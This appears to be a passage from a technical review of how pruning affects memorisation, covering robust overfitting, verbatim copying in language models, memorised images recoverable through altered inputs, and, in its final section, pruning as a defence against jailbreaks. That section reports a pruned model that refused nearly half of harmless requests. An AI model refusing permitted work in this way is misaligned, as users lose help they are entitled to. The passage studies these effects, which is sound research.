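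They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs and attacked it with 20-step PGD at 8/255. The table gives robust accuracy on test photographs at its peak during training and at the end. The last column gives the gap in robust accuracy between training and test photographs.

| Network | Best | Final | Gap (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full network | 51.10% | 43.61% | 38.82 |
| Small network, same number of weights as at 90% sparsity | 46.81% | 45.48% | 13.86 |
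| Random pruning, 90% | 47.09% | 44.97% | 15.11 |
| Robust Bird, 90% | 49.09% | 46.56% | 16.62 |
| Flying Bird, 90% | 50.97% | 48.10% | 20.07 |
| Flying Bird+, starting at 90% | 50.88% | 49.27% | 15.16 |

At the end of training, the Flying Bird+ network was 5.7 points more robust than the full network. When training was stopped at each network's best point, the full network was ahead by 0.2 points. Flying Bird+ beat the full network's best result by 0.6 points when it started from 80% sparsity. Sparsity therefore prevented most of the damage from long training but added little to what early stopping already achieves. Training the sparse network also took much less computation.

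Robust Bird's results count against Ye and colleagues' claim that pruning before adversarial training is not feasible. At 80% sparsity, its best robust accuracy was 0.9 points below the full network's. It worked better when the search for weights used ordinary training instead of adversarial training.

Chen and colleagues attribute the improvement to regularisation and to a flatter loss, meaning one that changes less when the weights change. They did not measure memorisation scores or check which training examples the sparse networks failed to fit. But Feldman's result that the average memorisation score nearly equals the gap between training and test accuracy should also hold if "correct" means correct under attack. By that measure, average memorisation fell from about 0.39 in the full network to about 0.15 with Flying Bird+. This is reasonable evidence that the sparse networks memorised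 less, but it doesn't show whether the examples they no longer memorised were mainly rare, mislabelled, or ordinary photographs that were hard to defend.

Less memorisation did not reliably make a network more robust either. The small network had the narrowest gap, but its best robust accuracy was the lowest, presumably because it also failed to learn useful patterns. With VGG-16 on CIFAR-10, Robust Bird narrowed the gap from 28.0 to 23.6 points, yet final robust accuracy fell from 42.7% to 41.7%. Limiting memorisation may still explain part of the benefit in ResNet-18. One could test this by tracking the hardest training examples in full and sparse networks and checking whether the networks that avoid robust overfitting are the ones that never fit those examples.

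## Pruned language models and image generators

Language models and image generators can reproduce their training data outright, so researchers can look for memorisation by comparing a model's output with its training set, whereas memorisation in a classifier shows only in its labels and probabilities. Pruning usually reduces copying, but so does almost any damage to the model, and a pruned model may still contain training data that it no longer copies in the standard test.

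### How researchers measure copying

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts each token from the ones before it. In *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories*, Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro (2026) give the model the first k tokens of a training passage and let it continue, always taking the most probable next token. They count the passage as memorised if the next k tokens match the original exactly, and they test k at 16, 32 and 50. In *Controllable Memorization in LLMs via Weight Pruning*, Ni, Wang and colleagues (2025) report an exact extraction rate, which is the share of passages that a model completes exactly, and a fractional extraction rate, which is the average share of tokens that match.

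A small change to a language model can greatly reduce exact copying. For example, if pruning gives each token an independent 5% chance of changing, the model reproduces a memorised 32-token passage without error only 19% of the time.

For images, researchers need a rule for how close an output must be to a training image to count as a copy. *Provable Separations between Memorization and Generalization in Diffusion Models* (2025) counts a generated image as a copy if the nearest training image is at most a third as far away as the second nearest. For example, an image at distances of 3 and 10 from them counts as a copy. This rule can miss copies of images that have near-duplicates in the training set, because such a copy is close to both the original and its near-duplicate. Kowalczuk, Hintersdorf and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Dori*, use a network trained to detect copied images and count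 a similarity above 0.7 as a copy. They distinguish verbatim copies, which match almost pixel for pixel, from template copies, which reproduce only part of an image, such as its background.

None of these tests measures what the model would have done without the example, as Feldman's definition of label memorisation requires. The difference matters most for repeated material. Suppose a software licence appears 1,000 times in the training data. A language model will probably continue it word for word, but leaving out one copy would change almost nothing, so each copy would have a memorisation score near zero. Ni and colleagues cite a 2022 finding by Carlini and colleagues that repetition in the training data, larger models and longer prompts all contribute to copying. Kowalczuk and colleagues say that image generators copy less when developers remove duplicates from the training data.

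The passages a model copies may therefore be among the most common in its training set, unlike the sink dog, which is rare. Some may not need memorising, since a model that has learned to count can continue a list of numbers it has never seen. Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro leave it to future work to compare the copied passages with equally predictable ones that the model has not memorised.

### Removing single weights from language models

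In *Pruning as a Defense*, Gupta, Waghela and colleagues (2025) applied simple pruning techniques to Pythia, a family of openly available language models, using models with 160 million to 12 billion weights. They found that pruning reduced copying. They also present it as a defence against membership inference, but did not run a membership test.

Ni and colleagues showed that which weights are removed can matter more than how many. They removed 30% of the weights from six GPT-Neo and Pythia models, using three common methods and one of their own. The common methods were magnitude pruning; Wanda, which scores each weight by its size multiplied by the size of the signal it receives; and SparseGPT, which also adjusts the remaining weights to keep each layer's output nearly the same.

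Ni and colleagues' method leaves the weights unchanged and learns which ones to switch off. They train this choice on ordinary web text so that the model still predicts text well, and can add a second goal based on 14,000 passages from the training data. This goal either lowers the loss on those passages to increase copying, or moves it towards a chosen higher value to reduce copying. Raising the loss without limit made the choice of weights unstable. They then tested copying on 1,000 other passages from the same collection.

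The table gives the exact extraction rate, followed by perplexity on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. A perplexity of 20 means that the model's average uncertainty about each token equals that of a choice among 20 equally likely tokens.

| Weights removed (30%) | GPT-Neo, 1.3 billion weights | Pythia, 2.8 billion weights |
| --- | --- | --- |
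| None | 45.1% / 105.2 | 49.4% / 20.1 |
| Magnitude pruning | 0.3% / 286.1 | 2.6% / 27.0 |
| SparseGPT | 14.5% / 105.2 | 16.2% / 21.7 |
| Wanda | 15.4% / 126.9 | 21.5% / 21.4 |
| Learned, no goal for copying | 0.1% / 31.6 | 0.3% / 23.1 |
| Learned, to reduce copying | 0.0% / 30.2 | 0.0% / 23.1 |
| Learned, to increase copying | 60.3% / 35.3 | 51.0% / 21.7 |

Among the three common methods, magnitude pruning reduced copying most but also did the most damage to the model's predictions. The learned choices of what to prune reduced copying with less damage. On Pythia, two of them nearly eliminated exact copying while raising perplexity only from 20.1 to 23.1. One Pythia model averaged 48.6% on seven sets of questions before pruning, 48.0% after pruning to reduce copying, and 41.9% after magnitude pruning.

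GPT-Neo's perplexity on WikiText fell to less than a third of its original value, even though pruning had removed 30% of its weights. Learning which weights to keep had evidently adapted the model to new text, much as fine-tuning would. This may also explain why copying almost disappeared even when the program was not set to reduce it. Ni and colleagues suggest instead that the pruned model generalises better and so depends less on memorised text.

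The increase in GPT-Neo's copying from 45.1% to 60.3% is more surprising. The remaining weights kept their original values, and the test passages were not the ones used to choose those weights. Unless the two sets of passages overlapped, the original model must therefore have contained text that it did not reproduce in the standard test. When Ni and colleagues dropped the requirement of 30% sparsity, the program removed only 0.3% of the weights, yet copying rose to 65.5%. When the goal was to increase copying, removing more weights reduced exact extraction only slightly, from 61.5% at 20% sparsity to 54.4% at 50%.

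In classifiers, planted wrong labels mostly survived until sparsity was very high, often above 90%, but in these language models 30% sparsity more than halved exact copying with any of the common methods. Part of the difference comes from how copying is measured. Wanda reduced Pythia's exact extraction rate by 56% but its fractional rate by only 35%, from 73.8% to 48.3%, which is expected if a few wrong tokens spoil many exact copies. The common methods also didn't train the models further on the copied passages, whereas the pruned classifiers were usually trained again on their wrong labels.

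### Removing attention heads

Most current language models contain attention heads, which are small units that pick out relevant earlier tokens and pass information from them to the token the model is working on. Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro removed heads from GPT-2-XL, a model from 2019 with 1.5 billion weights, and from two Pythia models. They gave each head h a switch with an adjustable value α_h and minimised

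max(0, L_pruned − L_original − log r) + λ · Σ σ(α_h)

Here L is the loss on a sample of text and r the largest permitted rise in perplexity, as a ratio. With r set to 1, the first term is zero unless pruning makes predictions worse. The function σ turns each α_h into a number between 0 and 1, and the program switches a head off when this number is 0.5 or below. The second term therefore pushes every head towards being switched off, with a strength set by λ. The program never uses the memorised passages to choose the heads.

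The comparison results are averages over five random choices of the same number of heads to remove. The table shows results when the program chose heads using WikiText. The copying columns give the number of 32-token continuations that the model reproduced exactly.

| | GPT-2-XL | Pythia, 2.8 billion weights | Pythia, 6.9 billion weights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Heads removed | 729 of 1,200 | 396 of 1,024 | 374 of 1,024 |
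| Perplexity, original | 10.08 | 7.56 | 6.90 |
| Perplexity, chosen heads removed | 9.16 | 7.32 | 6.73 |
| Perplexity, random heads removed | 146.82 | 18.30 | 17.20 |
| Copies, original | 5,540 | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| Copies, chosen heads removed | 473 | 2,875 | 3,500 |
| Copies, random heads removed | 330 | 4,326 | 4,751 |

Judged by copying alone, random pruning looks like the better treatment for GPT-2-XL, because it left 330 copies and the learned choice left 473. But the randomly pruned model had a perplexity of 146.82, up from 10.08, so it could hardly predict ordinary text either. A model that produced nonsense would copy nothing, which is why a count of copies means little without a measure of what else the model can still do. (The random counts for GPT-2-XL may contain a slip, because the paper prints exactly the same three counts for a second experiment in which only 558 heads were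 removed.)

The learned choice reduced copying by 91.5% in GPT-2-XL and slightly improved perplexity. The perplexity result is weaker evidence than it seems, because the program chose the heads using other text from the collection on which perplexity was measured. When Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro chose heads using LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, they likewise reported performance on LAMBADA. The tables therefore don't show whether a model pruned using one kind of text still performed well on the other. GPT-2-XL's copied passages came from web pages, so some of the fall in copying might reflect a general loss of ability on web text.

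The model's confidence gives some evidence against such a general loss. Before pruning, GPT-2-XL's raw score for its first-choice token was 7.68 higher than for its second choice on memorised passages, and 2.02 higher on other passages. Pruning halved the first margin to 3.86 but lowered the second only to 1.76. On memorised passages, the first choice was typically about 2,200 times as likely as the second before pruning and about 47 times as likely afterwards. However, these margins measure only confidence, which can stay the same while predictions get worse.

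More heads also focused almost entirely on a single earlier token when the passage was memorised. In GPT-2-XL, this happened 1.76 times as often as on other passages before pruning and 1.32 times as often afterwards. Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro suggest that many heads focusing on the same token jointly push the model towards the memorised continuation, and that removing some of them weakens this effect, but they note that the evidence is only correlational. Pruning with WikiText and with LAMBADA removed different sets of heads, and both reduced copying, so they conclude that no small group of heads is responsible for it.

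They also warn that fewer exact copies don't guarantee privacy, since prompting the model or choosing its tokens differently might still recover the text.

### Rarely active features inside a pruned model

In experiments by Hooker and colleagues and by Holste and colleagues, pruning tended to harm performance on unusual images and rare diseases first. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó, 2026) uses "rare" in a different sense when it reports the seemingly opposite result that rare features in language models survive pruning better than frequent ones.

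Borobia and colleagues trained one sparse autoencoder on the original model and another on the pruned model. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites the signals inside a model as combinations of a few entries from a large dictionary. Each entry, called a feature, is a direction in the space of signals and might become active on, say, the names of chemicals. The researchers counted a feature as surviving if it and a feature in the other dictionary were each other's closest match, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

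They then sorted the features by how often they were active. When magnitude pruning removed 30% of the weights of Gemma 3 1B, a model with about a billion weights, 76.0% of the features in the rarest fifth survived, compared with 14.6% in the most frequent fifth. Rare features survived more often in all three models tested. Borobia and colleagues suggest that frequent features depend on weights that many features share, so pruning is more likely to disturb them.

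The way Borobia and colleagues matched features suggests a simpler explanation. Two dictionaries trained on the same model from different random starting values shared only 1.1 to 3.9% of their features, yet 52.1% of features matched between the original Gemma and the version with 30% of its weights removed. Dictionaries for the same model should match better than dictionaries for different models, unless the dictionaries for different models have something else in common. Borobia and colleagues used the same random seed as the reference for comparisons between models, so both dictionaries probably began with the same values. A feature that is rarely active gets few updates during training and may stay close to its starting value in both dictionaries. It would then be counted as surviving pruning, regardless of how pruning had changed the model.

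One of their more extreme results fits this explanation. Removing half of Gemma's weights with Wanda raised its perplexity from 64 to about 34,000, so it could no longer predict text, yet 65.2% of its rarest features still counted as surviving. Surviving features were also no more important than lost ones, since removing a single feature of either kind changed the original model's output by almost exactly the same amount. Borobia and colleagues regard the large gap between the two match rates as evidence that pruning has a real effect on features. Repeating the comparison with different seeds for the two dictionaries would show which explanation is right.

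Even if rare features survive, rare examples may not. A feature that is active on one token in 10,000 is active about 150 times in the 1.5 million tokens used to train each dictionary, so the model could have learned it from many examples. A rare example may also consist entirely of frequent features. The sink dog is an unusual combination of a dog, a jumper and a sink.

### Copying in image generators

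The image generators in these studies are diffusion models. To train one, a program adds random noise to training images, and a network learns to predict the noise. To create an image, the model starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time.

*Provable Separations between Memorization and Generalization in Diffusion Models* shows that the training goal itself rewards copying. With a limited set of training images x₁ to xₙ, the function that achieves the lowest possible training loss is

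−(1/σ²) · Σ wᵢ(x) · (x − αxᵢ)

where x is the noisy image, σ² the amount of noise and α a factor for how far the original has faded. The weights wᵢ(x) add up to 1 and are largest for the training images most likely to have produced x. When little noise remains, nearly all the weight falls on one training image, and the next step moves x towards it. A model that learned this function perfectly would only ever reproduce its training images. It can create new ones because its network falls short of the lowest possible loss.

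The paper argues that pruning should favour new images over copies, because the copying function needs a larger network as the training set grows and the function for the true distribution of images does not. Its theorem proves less than this, since it gives network sizes that are large enough for each function but doesn't show that smaller ones would fail. For the true distribution, the size it gives grows like ε^(−d/2β), where ε is the permitted error, d the number of values in an image and β a measure of smoothness. With 3,072 values, an error of 0.1 and β = 2, this is 10⁷⁶⁸, far larger than the size it gives for copying a few thousand images.

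To test the idea, the researchers trained a diffusion model on 5,000 randomly chosen CIFAR-10 images. They then removed the 20% of its attention heads that contributed least when little noise remained, and fine-tuned the model. They compared this with removing 20% of the heads at random. The table shows averages over five runs. FID measures how much a set of generated images differs from real ones, so lower values are better. Recall measures how much of the variety of real images the model covers.

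| | Near-copies | FID | Recall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original model | 73.82% | 15.47 | 0.08 |
| Least important heads removed | 68.58% | 15.07 | 0.12 |
| Random heads removed | 66.87% | 17.14 | 0.09 |

Pruning reduced copying by about 5 to 7 percentage points, and roughly two thirds of the generated images were still near-copies. As in GPT-2-XL, random pruning left the fewest copies but produced worse output. Removing the chosen heads did not worsen image quality, as measured by FID, although the apparent improvement of 0.4 is about as large as the variation between runs. Fine-tuning on the same 5,000 images may have restored some of the copying, as it can restore memorisation in classifiers.

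A model that generates near-copies three quarters of the time is an extreme case, and its small training set makes such copying much more likely. Large image generators copy a small number of their training images, and researchers have tried to remove those one at a time.

### Images that pruning conceals

Kowalczuk and colleagues tested two such methods on Stable Diffusion v1.4, a 2022 model that generates images from written descriptions. They used descriptions known to make it reproduce training images, chosen from a set of 500. Newer generators were trained on more carefully deduplicated data, and there is no comparable public list of images they have memorised.

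Both methods look for the parts of the network that respond unusually strongly to the description of a memorised image. NeMo, by Hintersdorf and colleagues, deletes whole neurons. The method by Chavhan and colleagues adapts Wanda's scores to delete single weights. It deletes the weights that score highest for the memorised description, which ordinary pruning would keep.

After pruning, Kowalczuk and colleagues searched for altered inputs that would make the model generate the images again. They counted an image as memorised if the model reproduced it in at least one of ten attempts.

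| | Original description | Altered input |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Memorised images, no pruning | 98% | – |
| Memorised images, after NeMo | 20% | 99% |
| Memorised images, after Wanda | 0% | 72% |
| Images not memorised | 0% | 0% |

Wanda had removed every memorised image according to the usual test, but most of them were still in the network. The last row is an important check, because an input adjusted for long enough can make a generator produce almost any image. Kowalczuk and colleagues therefore limited the search for inputs. The limited search recovered memorised images but practically no others, so the information must have come mostly from the network rather than from the input.

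They conclude that pruning had broken the link between a description and its image without erasing the image. Different inputs that led to the same image also produced different activity inside the network, and the two pruning methods chose different weights for the same image. This suggests that no small set of weights holds a memorised image. Studies that located a classifier's memorised labels in a few neurons, such as Maini and colleagues', may face the same problem, because deleting neurons can change the answer to one input without removing what the network learned.

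Kowalczuk and colleagues report that training the whole network against altered inputs removed memorised images more reliably than pruning. The method resembles adversarial training. The program repeatedly searches for inputs that bring a memorised image back and adjusts the weights until those inputs no longer do so.

### Whether pruning changes the response to harmful prompts

Developers train many language models to refuse harmful requests, and some users write prompts to get round the refusals. These prompts differ from adversarial changes to a photograph because they do not have to stay close to an original, and because a judge has to decide whether the answer is harmful.

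Li, Wang and Duan (2026), in *Safety-Potential Pruning for Enhancing Safety Prompts Against VLM Jailbreaking Without Retraining*, studied models that take both pictures and text. They measured defence success, the share of harmful requests for which a separate safety model judged the answer safe. In most tests, the model also received a safety prompt, an instruction to refuse harmful requests. Their pruning method keeps weights that respond to this instruction. For each input channel j, they compare the size of the signal with and without the safety prompt:

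Sⱼ = ‖signal with safety prompt‖² − ‖signal without it‖²

score of a weight = |weight| · √max(Sⱼ, 0)

If the squared size of a signal rises from 5 to 9, Sⱼ is 4, and a weight of 0.3 on that channel scores 0.6. If the signal doesn't grow, every weight on the channel scores zero and is pruned first. The table shows average defence success over three collections of harmful requests.

| | LLaVA-V1.6-Mistral-7B | InstructBLIP-Vicuna-7B |
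| --- | --- | --- |
| No pruning, no safety prompt | 64.4% | 72.7% |
| No pruning | 78.0% | 86.6% |
| Magnitude pruning, 20% / 50% | 73.9% / 70.3% | 80.3% / 87.8% |
| SparseGPT, 20% / 50% | 79.2% / 71.1% | 87.3% / 95.5% |
| Wanda, 20% / 50% | 79.9% / 70.4% | 80.5% / 94.4% |
| Safety-Potential Pruning, 20% / 50% | 83.9% / 83.5% | 87.6% / 96.5% |

At 50% sparsity, all three ordinary methods lowered defence success in LLaVA and raised it in InstructBLIP, so pruning itself has no consistent effect. Removing 20% of InstructBLIP's weights with Wanda made the model less safe, while removing 50% made it safer. One possible reason is that the collections contain only harmful requests, so a badly damaged model that answers with nonsense counts as defending itself against all of them, just as it stops copying training text. Li and colleagues (not the group who surveyed memorisation) also tested the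 models on ordinary questions about pictures and report that their own method preserved performance well.

In *Pruning Unsafe Tickets*, Si, Li and colleagues (2026) show the drawbacks more fully. They scored weights by how much more active they were during unsafe answers than during safe ones, then removed the highest-scoring weights from one part of the network at a time until about 3% were gone. In Mistral-7B, a language model with seven billion weights, unsafe answers to harmful requests fell from 22.8% to 1.17%. But the model also refused 46.0% of harmless requests, up from 22.7%, and its general usefulness score fell from 8.07 to 7.13. Some of the improvement in safety therefore came from refusing more often.

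The choice of weights mattered here too. When Si and colleagues removed 3% of the weights in a single pass, spread evenly over the network, 11.2% of the answers were still unsafe and the usefulness score fell sharply to 2.70. In two larger Mistral models, the gradual method reduced unsafe answers from 24.2% to 4.33% and from 15.8% to 3.83%. Refusals of harmless requests rose less, by about 8 points in each model.

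The safety results in both papers don't show whether forgetting particular examples made a pruned model safer or less safe. They measure whether answers are harmful, and a harmful answer need not repeat any training text. Si and colleagues do suppose that models retain unsafe behaviour from their early training in small subnetworks, which resembles memorisation. But copying and refusals may well change independently, since Ni and colleagues could raise or lower copying at the same sparsity with little change in the model's other abilities.
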